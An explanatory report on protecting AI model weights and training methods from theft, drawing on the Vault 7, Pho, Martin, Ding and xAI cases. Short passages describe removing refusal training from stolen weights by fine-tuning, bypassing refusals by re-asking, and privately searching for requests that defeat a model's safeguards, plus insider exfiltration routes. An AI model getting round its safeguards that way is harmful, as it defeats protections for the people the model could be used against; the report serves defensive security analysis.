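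These measures are meant to contain models, not to prevent theft of their weights, but size matters more here than almost anywhere else. A gap that lets a model look up an answer may be far too narrow to carry its weights out. At 10 kilobits per second, a speed chosen only for illustration, a hidden channel would take about 51 years to carry two terabytes and six months to carry a copy 100 times smaller. Isolation usually fails through small gaps, and the weights are too big for most of them. Size doesn't protect research methods, because an important one can fit in a short file.

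The isolation is also incomplete by design. Kitson reports that some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, and staff need a way to reach the cluster. Each connection can carry data out, so the company still needs to cap the data leaving through every one. Cutting off the models' web access does not stop a researcher from taking files out if her own connection lets her download them. Anthropic has taken a narrower step toward isolation by turning off live web access for its internal evaluations.

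### Drives and closed networks

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to any other network, and described egress limits as a step toward that. An air gap would stop the remote attacker whom Brown and colleagues describe, but it would also bring the company closer to the conditions on DevLAN, where Schulte most likely used a drive. Once a network is closed, a drive becomes the obvious way to take data out, and two terabytes fits easily on one.

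Whether an insider can steal weights on a drive depends on which machines they can physically reach. A researcher whose company trains in a cloud provider's data center may have no physical access to the servers, and would first have to copy the weights to a laptop or another machine with an open port. If the company's protected network covers only the data center, that copy is an outgoing transfer, and the egress limit can slow it down. If the protected network also covers the office, the limit doesn't apply to the copy.

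Technicians in the data center don't have this problem, since they can reach the servers directly. A large file system normally spreads each checkpoint across many disks, so a technician who pulls one disk from a rack gets only fragments, and encryption can make even those unreadable. Plugging a drive into a running server is more dangerous, because the server may already have decrypted the files. Disabling the ports and requiring two people in the room would protect against this better than any limit on the network. Anthropic's list of physical measures also includes procedures for securely destroying storage media, which address theft from discarded disks.

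An air gap is also practical for only some copies of a model. RAND assumed that developers would need to keep their models available online. A developer could air-gap unfinished checkpoints and retired models, but the weights used to serve customers have to be on machines connected to the internet, even if only indirectly.

Size still offers some protection against a patient insider. Martin took material home for nearly two decades and Pho for five years. A stored checkpoint doesn't change, so an insider could copy it in pieces, and two terabytes spread over five years of working days is only 1.6 gigabytes a day. But by the time he finished, newer models would have long overtaken the one he was stealing. A cap on outbound data can therefore protect a model even if nobody notices the theft, provided the cap is low enough to make the copying take years rather than two weeks.

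The size of model weights protects them best when a thief has to send them over a slow, monitored connection or, like Schulte, has only an hour alone with the files. Size offers little protection against an administrator who can raise the cap on outgoing data, and almost none against someone who can attach a drive to a machine that holds the weights. A company that relies on size therefore still has to control the physical ports on those machines.

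## What a thief can do with stolen tools and stolen weights

The damage from stolen files depends on what the thief needs to run them, whether the owner can make them useless, how quickly they lose value, and whether using them reveals the theft. Stolen weights are harder to use than stolen hacking tools, but the weights' owner has far fewer ways to respond.

### What a thief needs

A hacking tool is usually a small program that runs on an ordinary computer. The thief also needs a target with the flaw that the tool exploits, and enough skill to operate the tool. WikiLeaks made the CIA's tools easier to learn by publishing the agency's user and training guides. But some of the tools worked only with help from someone who had access to the target's network. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Schulte and his colleagues worked on tools for operations that involved such a person. A thief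 working without one would have got little from those tools.

A thief needs much more to use stolen model weights than to use stolen hacking tools. The weights are only numbers, so the thief also needs software that performs the model's arithmetic, chips with enough memory, and the model's configuration, which includes the number and size of its layers and the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. Free software such as vLLM can run many published designs, but if a leading developer's private design differs from all of them, the thief has to write the missing parts. Checkpoint files usually label each block of weights with its name and dimensions, so a skilled engineer can work out much of the design from them, and an insider who works on the model may know the rest.

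Memory is the bigger obstacle. If the weights take up *S* gigabytes and each chip has *m* gigabytes of memory, the thief needs about

*n* = 1.2 · *S*/*m*

chips, rounded up. The factor of 1.2 is a rough allowance for the working memory a model uses while it answers. Long documents and many simultaneous users need more. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes, and its B300, from 2025, has 288.

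| Model and format | Size of the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 30 | 9 |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 15 | 5 |
| 1 trillion weights, four bits each | 0.5 TB | 8 | 3 |
| 2.8 trillion weights, four bits each | 1.4 TB | 21 | 6 |

Developers commonly run models at half or a quarter of the two-byte size, as Brown and colleagues note, so the smaller formats are realistic. Servers for AI work often hold eight chips, which means that a single server with 2022 hardware could run a trillion-weight model at four bits. Leading developers do not publish the size of their models, and some may be larger. The last row is the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as described by the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models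 Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A state intelligence service or a rival AI developer already has the hardware to run a stolen model. A criminal group can rent it by the hour or hijack it, as intruders did with Ray clusters. A disgruntled employee could also rent a server, but he would leave a payment record and put the stolen model on another company's machine. He could instead load the weights into ordinary server memory and accept very slow answers. Martin's drives could have held many copies of a trillion-weight model, but his home computers probably could not have run one at a useful speed.

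This obstacle protects a developer only from thieves who want to run the model themselves. Schulte gave the CIA's files to WikiLeaks, and an employee with the same motive could post weights he couldn't run himself.

### Patching a flaw and recalling a model

The owner of a stolen hacking tool can often make it useless by telling the software's maker about the flaw that the tool exploits. As Schneier explains in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, the NSA alerted Microsoft when it realized that the Shadow Brokers had stolen EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Nobody has publicly proved how the group got it.

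Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers released the tool that exploited it in April. On May 12, almost two months (59 days) after the patch, attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment. It reached networks in more than 150 countries (Central Florida Public Media, *WannaCry Ransomware*, 2017). In England it disrupted over a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, and led to thousands of canceled appointments and operations (Infosecurity Magazine, *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*).

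WannaCry worked only on computers without the patch, so the NSA's warning to Microsoft prevented a much larger disaster. But organizations still had to install the patch. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's own technology body had issued critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to patch their systems.

Getting patches to users quickly has since become more important. In October 2026 the research organization Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Telling a software maker about a stolen tool is still the right response, but the fix can now show other attackers how to exploit the flaw.

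Stolen weights have no equivalent of a patch. A model does not depend on a flaw in someone else's software, and it runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop a copy by changing anything on its own machines. According to the AI Security Institute, a British government body, a company that releases weights deliberately also loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

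Developers typically run separate programs to screen customers' requests and the model's answers, and a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get these safeguards. The weights do include the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A thief can reverse this training by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing than the model's original training. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Sometimes they don't need to undo it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers mostly got past this by asking again.

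Developers usually add refusal training in the later stages, so a thief who takes an earlier checkpoint may have none to remove, though the model will be less polished.

When a company reads its own safety tests, it matters whether the model's outer safeguards were on. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading American models, and turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The results are a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights than the behavior of the safeguarded models that paying customers use.

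### What publication cost the CIA

Most of the known damage from Vault 7 came from exposure. The U.S. Department of Justice put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars and said the leak had placed personnel, programs and assets at risk. Its announcement does not mention any attack using the stolen tools.

Prosecutors quoted in Law&Crime's *'Digital Pearl Harbor'* (2024) said the CIA disconnected the development network and gave it to the FBI, along with every external device that had been connected to it. The developers had no computers for building tools, and some had to assess the damage instead. The agency also halted further operations and had to rebuild and redesign its tools, they said.

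The prosecutors sought a life sentence, so they had reason to emphasize the harm, and the public record does not break down the cost. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge thought the damage was massive but that its full extent would likely never be known.

Publication harmed past operations as well as future ones. A hacking tool leaves traces on the computers it enters, so anyone with its code or documentation can search old machines for those traces, work out that the CIA was there, and perhaps identify the person who helped. They don't need to attack anyone to do this, and they search their own machines, where the CIA can't see them.

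In an account quoted in emptywheel's *Josh Schulte Sentenced to 40 Years* (2024), Schulte argued after the leak that an intelligence service would be unlikely to publish stolen tools. They were "MUCH more valuable undiscovered by the media or the nation that lost them," because the new owner could secretly trace the other side's operations. emptywheel notes that most of the source code he took has never been publicly accounted for, and suspects that Russia benefited. No court has found that it did, and the code may have stayed with WikiLeaks.

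Almost all the harm from stolen weights comes from what someone does with the model afterward. Unlike stolen hacking tools, weights do not expose their owner's past. They contain no list of customers and no record of what people used the model for, although a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training text.

A disruption like the CIA's could still happen at an AI company. If investigators had to isolate a research cluster and examine every machine, training would stop, and the company might not be able to tell whether the intruder had changed anything. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for eleven days in 2026 over an incident in which it reported no theft.

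### Whether use gives the thief away

A thief who wants to stay hidden takes a risk by using a stolen hacking tool. The tool has to run on the victim's computer, where antivirus software may record it, and security companies compare samples from many victims. If the original owner sees its own code in one of those samples, it learns about the theft.

A thief can run a stolen model on his own hardware, so the developer sees no login or request. The output is usually ordinary text or code. Even if someone finds that code in an attack, it would be hard to show which model wrote it, or whether the attacker had stolen the model or just paid for an account.

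Selling access to a stolen model is much riskier, because the developer can buy an account and ask questions to which its own model gives unusual answers. Matching answers would be good evidence that the service uses either the stolen weights or a model trained on the original's answers, though they would not show which. A state that keeps the model for its own staff avoids this test.

### The argument that open-weight models make theft pointless

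A stolen hacking tool can keep its value for years, then lose most of it in a day when the software maker learns of the flaw. A stolen model loses value more gradually, as better ones appear. A serious objection to spending heavily on securing weights is therefore that, if anyone can download a model only a few months behind the best, a thief who steals the best one gets only a few months' head start.

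Several groups measured the gap between open and closed models in 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index of ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch's index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single model on a set of benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked for when a publicly available closed model had first matched an open model's score.

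| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | Best open models, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
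| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall ability | About 3 months |

These figures support the objection. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with a closed model on tasks that both always solved, and found that at advertised prices DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and the closed model cost $12.50. A criminal who wants a capable model without monitoring can legally download one, so it would be foolish to break into an AI company for a slightly better model.

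But public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on benchmarks whose questions were secret. One possible explanation is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

The number of months a model lags behind is also a poor measure of what it can do. Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, it never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active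 defenders, so none of these models had to avoid being caught. For a thief who wants a hacking model, those few months could determine whether an attack works.

The other reply is that the published gap starts from the wrong date. It runs from the day a closed model becomes available to the public, but the company had the model before that, and an insider could have taken it then. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company finishes a model *u* months before releasing it, open models match it *L* months after the release, and a thief takes it *a* months after it is finished. His lead over what anyone can download is then

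*u* + *L* − *a*.

If *u* is 3 and *L* is 4, a thief who takes the model on the day it is finished has a seven-month lead. If he takes it two months after release, *a* is 5 and the lead is two months. Companies do not publish *u*, and it probably varies a great deal, so the reply shows that the gap understates the loss, but not by how much.

The open models may also fail to catch up on schedule. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether they would match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. But Mozilla found some evidence that open models are catching up. The length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

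Thiergart took up the objection in her 2025 talk, asking why security still mattered if China was catching up with its own open models. Her main answer was sabotage. She argued that once AI systems do much of the research, if a rival damages a developer's work at the wrong moment, the developer may never regain its position. That is a good reason to secure a research cluster, but it doesn't show that stolen weights are valuable.

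A thief can use stolen weights against the model's customers. With the weights, he can calculate how each small change to a request affects the answer, and search in private for requests that defeat the model's safeguards. Some of these requests may then work on the public service, which runs the same model. Requests found using an equally capable open model would be less likely to work, because its weights are different.

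The objection holds for criminals who want a generally capable model and for old checkpoints, but not for a new, unreleased model, especially one that is unusually good at hacking, or for a leak to the public. The gap exists because the best weights are secret, so posting them online would close it that day.

A company can rank its checkpoints by age, because a model is most valuable to a thief when it has just finished training. One that Anthropic retired years ago is worth little. An egress limit, which slows a thief down, also protects weights better than hacking tools, because weights lose value during the delay, while a tool is still useful after six months if nobody else has found the flaw it exploits.

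### Preparing for a theft

The CIA's task force criticized the agency's hackers for building tools while neglecting "to also prepare mitigation packages if those tools were exposed." Such a package would presumably include a description of the flaw the tool exploits, ready to send to the software maker, and a list of the operations at risk if the tool were discovered. Writing it in advance matters because investigators may take the computers of the people who know the tool best.

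According to eWeek, John Bambenek of the security company Fidelis Cybersecurity asked intelligence agencies in 2017 for procedures to give software makers and security companies the relevant information as soon as a tool leaked, before anyone used it in an attack. The NSA's warning to Microsoft shows that an agency can do this even when it would rather keep the flaw secret.

An AI developer can't prepare a patch for its model, but it can make a stolen copy traceable with a hidden mark like the one Brown and colleagues tested. They spread the mark's 128 bits across randomly chosen weights in one layer, and calculating the mark took a tenth of a second on a single chip. The mark survived a short period of further training, but a thief who knew about it might train for longer.

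The developer has to add such a mark before the theft. It could give every job on the cluster a differently marked copy and record which account received each one. If the weights later appeared online, investigators could start from the account that received that copy, whereas the CIA had only file dates and scraps of deleted logs. The account wouldn't prove a person's guilt, especially on a cluster with shared credentials. Two insiders could also compare their copies to find where the marks differ.

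A disclosure plan costs even less. It should state who decides that a theft has probably happened, which government bodies and other companies hear about it, and how soon. The plan should not require certainty, because the company may never have it. Seven months after the CIA learned of its loss, its task force still could not say how much the thief had taken. A company that waits for proof that someone copied the whole model could easily still be waiting when the thief uses it. Without a plan, the company will decide whether to disclose a theft when silence is in its commercial interest, as it was for OpenAI in 2023.

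It is harder to warn defenders about a stolen model than about a stolen tool. The NSA could tell one company about one flaw, but an AI developer can't list the flaws a stolen model might find, which might include ones nobody has looked for yet. The developer can tell security agencies what the model did in hacking tests and which kinds of software it was best at attacking. Better still, before any theft, it can use the model to search widely used programs for flaws and report them so that the programs' makers can fix them.

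AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best systems before everyone has something similar. A theft ends that time early for one attacker, and only defenders who have already used it benefit. Judging by WannaCry, many probably won't have, since its victims hadn't installed a free patch that had been available for almost two months.

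## Copies at home and in personal accounts

No public evidence shows that Nghia Pho or Harold Martin meant to give anyone what they took. The NSA still lost the use of some of its methods because Pho had moved secret files to a place the agency could neither watch nor defend. People who work for AI developers also keep copies of their work on laptops and in online accounts. The harm such a copy could do depends on what it contains and on whether the employer controls the machine that holds it.

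### Pho's home computer

Pho said he had wanted to work from home and earn a promotion, but he knew the rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* reports that he had been trained in how to store and transport classified material and had signed numerous non-disclosure agreements.

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA files from a worker's home computer after Kaspersky's antivirus software detected the files. CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee sentenced to 66 months for taking home classified info* identifies the worker as Pho. Kaspersky Lab gives its own account in *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*.

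Antivirus software recognizes malicious programs by signatures, which are patterns taken from known examples. In 2014 Kaspersky was writing signatures for the tools of a group it called Equation, which journalists and security researchers later linked to the NSA. Between September 11 and November 17 of that year, the signatures triggered many alerts on one computer in the Baltimore area, covering 37 different files. The files' locations suggested that a developer of the tools had plugged in one or more removable drives.

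The software automatically sent the flagged files to Kaspersky. One was a compressed archive, which the software sent in full, including the parts it had not flagged. According to Kaspersky, the archive held what looked like source code for Equation tools and four documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted. Kaspersky says it kept only the malicious programs and found no sign that anything had left its network.

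The company also suggested another way the files could have escaped. Late on October 4, 2014, the computer's user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider into the machine. Kaspersky reasoned that the user must have turned off the antivirus software first, because it would otherwise have blocked the installation. Criminals could buy this backdoor on Russian forums, although the servers that controlled it that autumn were registered under what appeared to be a Chinese name. The antivirus software also raised 121 alerts unrelated to Equation in two months. Some were for password-stealing programs and similar tools that a developer of hacking tools might keep on purpose, so 121 alerts does not necessarily mean 121 infections.

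Kaspersky had good reason to prefer this explanation, because it was answering a charge that its product had helped Russian hackers. Its evidence came from its own records. Deleting the archive may have been responsible, but it also removed the best evidence of what the company had taken. Kaspersky says it gave the inquiry to analysts of non-Russian origin who worked outside Russia, but they were still its employees.

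The link to Pho is also circumstantial. Kaspersky did not name the computer's owner, though Pho lived in Ellicott City, near Baltimore, and wrote hacking tools for a living. The Wall Street Journal dated the incident to 2015 and called the man a contractor, but Pho was an employee. Kaspersky thought the newspaper's source had been unclear about the dates.

The American government has said much less in public. The Justice Department mentions neither Kaspersky nor Russia in its announcement. It says that Pho's conduct put intelligence methods at risk and made some of them unusable. In a letter to the court that CyberScoop quotes, former NSA director Mike Rogers complained that Pho had left sophisticated tools unprotected on internet-connected devices. He said this had forced the agency to abandon some of its work.

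The tools' exposure was enough to do harm, even though Rogers did not say in the passage quoted that anyone had stolen them. An agency that cannot tell whether a rival has its tools may have to act as if the rival does. Kaspersky and the Wall Street Journal disagree about who got the files, but Pho did not send them to anyone in either account. He connected a drive to a computer running ordinary software, and may then have installed a pirated program on it. The NSA could not have prevented either action, because it did not manage the computer and presumably did not know the files were there.

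### Martin's house and car

Martin hoarded files for much longer, nearly two decades. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Willful Retention*, he admitted knowing that removing the files risked a disclosure that would damage the United States and help its enemies.

When he moved from one agency to another, his old accounts presumably closed, but he still had the files in his house. Likewise, if a departing researcher already has a copy at home, an AI company doesn't remove it by promptly disabling her account.

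Nobody has shown that an outsider ever reached Martin's files, and he may simply have been lucky. Suppose that each home copy has a chance *h* of reaching an outsider in a given year, through an infected computer, a burglary or a lost drive. If *n* people each keep a copy for *t* years and the risks are independent,

P(at least one copy gets out) = 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

Nobody has measured *h*, but 1% a year will do for illustration.

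| Who keeps copies at home | For how long | Chance that at least one gets out |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 years, like Pho | 5% |
| One person | 20 years, roughly like Martin | 18% |
| 100 people | 1 year | 63% |

A hundred researchers who routinely keep copies at home or in personal accounts are more dangerous than one hoarder, even if each keeps the files for only a year. The habit is also harder to notice because nobody in the group stands out.

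### Managed and unmanaged machines

At the NSA, taking the material out of a secure building was already a crime. That rule would make little sense at most AI companies, where people take their laptops home every day. The important boundary at these companies is between company-managed machines and all others.

A company can encrypt the disk of a laptop it manages, block pirated programs, receive antivirus alerts and erase everything if the laptop is stolen, even when the employee takes it home. The company has none of these controls over an employee's personal cloud account, including one opened at the office. "Copies at home" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the problem at an AI developer, because a copy can leave the company's control while the employee is still at work.

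An AI company's files would also be unlikely to leak the way Pho's files reached Kaspersky. Antivirus software flagged his files because they were hacking tools, and it would not normally flag a training script or a file of model weights. A closer equivalent for an AI company is backup or synchronization software, which copies files regardless of what they contain.

### What an AI developer's staff could hold

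Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, but she did not name a company or say whether she meant leading models or small ones. Anthropic described its two-person approvals for access to weights that same month, and OpenAI moved its most advanced training offline in October 2026. Both steps should make it harder to casually copy the largest models, but they would not remove files that somebody had already downloaded.

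The material that staff could hold differs a great deal in size and use:

| Material | Typical size | Why a copy might be on a laptop | What a thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking tool and its source code | Megabytes | Its developer works on it there | A target with the right flaw |
| The full weights of a leading model | Terabytes | Daily work rarely requires one | At least one server of AI chips, and software to run the model |
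| A small experimental model | 2 gigabytes for a billion weights | To test an idea without waiting for the cluster | Little more than a good computer |
| Training code | Megabytes | Researchers write and fix it there | Chips, training data and engineers |
| A research method | From a sentence to a long document | Notes, slides and messages | Chips, data and people able to apply it |

The full weights are the least likely of these to be on a laptop, because an ordinary laptop could not run a leading model at a useful speed. A small experimental model is more likely to be there. A competitor might learn something from it about the developer's next model, even though it looks harmless because better ones are free to download. Researchers often try a new technique on a small model before they pay for a large run, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some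 of the methods used to make them.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The clearest proven case of an employee moving an AI developer's secrets to a personal account involved documents. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its supercomputing data centers. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

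Each PDF was a new file, so a security program that scanned for known documents leaving the network might not have recognized it. The account was also on Google Cloud, his employer's own service, so an upload from a Google laptop probably looked less suspicious than one to an unknown server.

Ding kept this up until April 2023. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The announcement does not mention model weights.

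The government has given different figures for how much Ding took. It announced that he took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, while Courthouse News reports a government count of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The larger number may include pages that held no trade secrets. Even 14,000 pages is a small amount of data. The CIA's task force equated 180 gigabytes with 11.6 million pages, and at that ratio 14,000 pages come to about 220 megabytes, though PDFs with diagrams would take up more. An egress limit of 1 megabit per second would hold up a two-terabyte model for 185 days, but Ding, who had about a year, could have sent 220 megabytes through it in half an hour.

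In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

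The espionage counts failed over what Ding intended and when he intended it. Prosecutors argued that a jury could trace the plan back to May 2022. Judge Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from his conduct in September or October 2023. In his ruling, he found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

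Ding's case differs from Pho's. By about June 2022, Ding was discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up, and his theft convictions stand unless his appeal succeeds. But the argument over dates also matters to a security team, because the files stayed in his account for eight months after the last upload and his plans changed during that time. A company that finds a private copy and accepts an innocent explanation knows, at best, the employee's current intentions, which may change.

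### Xuechen Li and xAI

The allegations against Xuechen Li are more serious in that they concern working code. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an early engineer in February 2024. In July 2025 he sold about $7 million of his shares back to the company. xAI's complaint, quoted by Sherwood News, alleges that on the day he completed the sale, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he personally controlled. Three days later he resigned to join OpenAI.

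xAI sued him on August 28. It said that he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he stole secrets and tried to cover his tracks, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). By the time of a hearing on September 2, the case had grown to include a possible criminal prosecution. Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force his client to incriminate himself (Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025)).

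xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. She wrote that Li and another engineer, named Fraiture, had transferred xAI's source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do it, the Daily Journal reported. This was not a finding that they took the code. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would be enough if they were true. xAI amended its complaint in March, and Lin dismissed it again without allowing another attempt (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). Neither ruling decided xAI's separate case against Li.

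While deciding whether OpenAI was liable, Lin observed that merely possessing trade secrets is not misappropriation, Courthouse News reported. But for a security team, a former employee's possession of the code is already a loss, because the company can no longer control who reads it next.

The alleged methods were ordinary. One engineer reportedly uploaded the company's entire codebase to a personal cloud account. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* describes an allegation that a former employee sent source code to a personal device by AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices. AirDrop files go directly from one device to the other, so equipment that measures data leaving the company's network would not detect the transfer.

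xAI filed its suit 34 days after the alleged copying, whereas Pho kept files at home for five years and Martin for nearly two decades. That is much faster, but it is still a long time for files that a person can copy again in minutes. A court can order someone to hand over devices and delete files. It can't establish that no further copy exists, just as nobody outside Kaspersky can confirm what happened to the archive.

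### Why code and methods resemble hacking tools

Ding's files and the xAI code have much in common with what Schulte stole. The CIA's developers kept source code in Stash and shared notes in Confluence. AI researchers also write code and explain it to one another, and they need both the code and the explanations to do their jobs. Training code resembles a hacking tool more closely than model weights do, for reasons that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues help to explain.

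Research methods differ in how complicated they are, how many people need them and where they are recorded. An employee can explain the simplest useful tricks in a few sentences, while a complete training system has tens of thousands of lines of code. Even that much code takes up little space. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of a two-terabyte model.

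Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong sign that the most valuable methods are also the largest, which would make them easier to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The mechanism lets a model weigh how much each word matters to the others, and the idea is compact enough to leak in a phone call. The twenty specialists in AI and security who contributed to the study rated exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees as dangers that even an amateur could exploit. The study also lists researchers' homes, shared offices and conferences as places with weaker physical security than a company's own buildings.

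Daily use makes the problem worse for code than for model weights. An engineer can fine-tune a model without downloading its weights, because the job runs on the cluster, but she has to see a program's code to fix it. Pieces of the code end up in her editor, her notes and her messages to colleagues, and these copies are legitimate until she takes them somewhere else. Pho was in the same position, as a developer of the tools he took home.

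The comparison is weaker for what a thief can do with the stolen material. A thief can run stolen tools given a suitable target, and stolen weights given enough hardware, but can't run a training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a method's value as "generative," meaning that a competitor can apply the method to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to train a model how to respond. Anyone who had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

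A research method is easier to steal than weights, but most thieves would find it harder to use, because only an organization with chips, data and skilled engineers can put it into practice. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he still needed their money to do it. A thief who lacks these resources could sell the method to a company that has them.

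### How much a method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If a thief obtains all the methods that a leading developer has found in a lead of *t* months, the computing he needs falls by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/8</sup>.

For a lead of one year, the thief's training costs would fall by a factor of about 2.8, so a run that would have cost $100 million would cost about $35 million. For two years, the factor is 8. A real thief would save less, because no single employee's laptop holds every improvement. The pace of improvement may also have changed since 2023.

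Models improve only partly because of better methods. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these methods have had about the same effect as tripling computing power every year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year. Together they amount to a 15-fold increase each year, and methods account for about two-fifths of that growth when it is counted in doublings (log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41).

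A company that locks up its weights but lets its training code spread across laptops therefore leaves a large part of its advantage unprotected. But researchers also need computing power to discover new methods, so a thief with little computing power could catch up once and then fall behind again. These figures also don't measure the value of any single method. Progress may come from hundreds of small improvements, in which case one stolen file would matter much less than a steady leak.

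A developer may still have good reason to protect its weights better than its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a company that aims for the fourth of five security levels for weights but only the second for methods, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The cases of Ding and Li suggest that insiders are more likely to take methods, though there are only two cases and one remains unproven. Both men are said to have taken what they could reach from their work laptops.

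### Synchronized devices and outside AI assistants

Ding had to upload his PDFs himself, but today an employee can lose control of a document without uploading anything. If an engineer signs in to her work laptop with a personal account to read her messages, the notes application may copy whatever she writes to her own cloud storage, and from there to her phone and home computer. Her draft of an idea for a new training method can reach all three by the evening, and she may never think of it as taking work home.

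A company can prevent much of this by blocking personal accounts on the laptops it manages. That doesn't help with notes an employee made earlier, and closing her work account when she leaves has no effect on her phone.

Code and written descriptions of methods can also leave through AI assistants, though weights are unlikely to. An engineer at an AI developer who pastes a failing training script into an outside chatbot has sent it to another company, which may be a direct competitor. If she used a personal account, her employer can't delete the conversation and may not know that it exists. What the chatbot provider keeps depends on its terms and the user's settings. None of the cases above involved an AI assistant.

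An AI assistant that can open files by itself poses a risk closer to what happened on the computer near Baltimore. Kaspersky Lab explains that antivirus software can access any file on the machine it protects, and that its own software sent back an archive containing other files nobody had asked for. Someone who lets an AI agent open any file on her home computer gives it similar access. If one of the folders holds an old copy of her employer's code, the agent may read it during an unrelated task and send parts of it to the provider's servers, so that she discloses it unintentionally, as Pho did.

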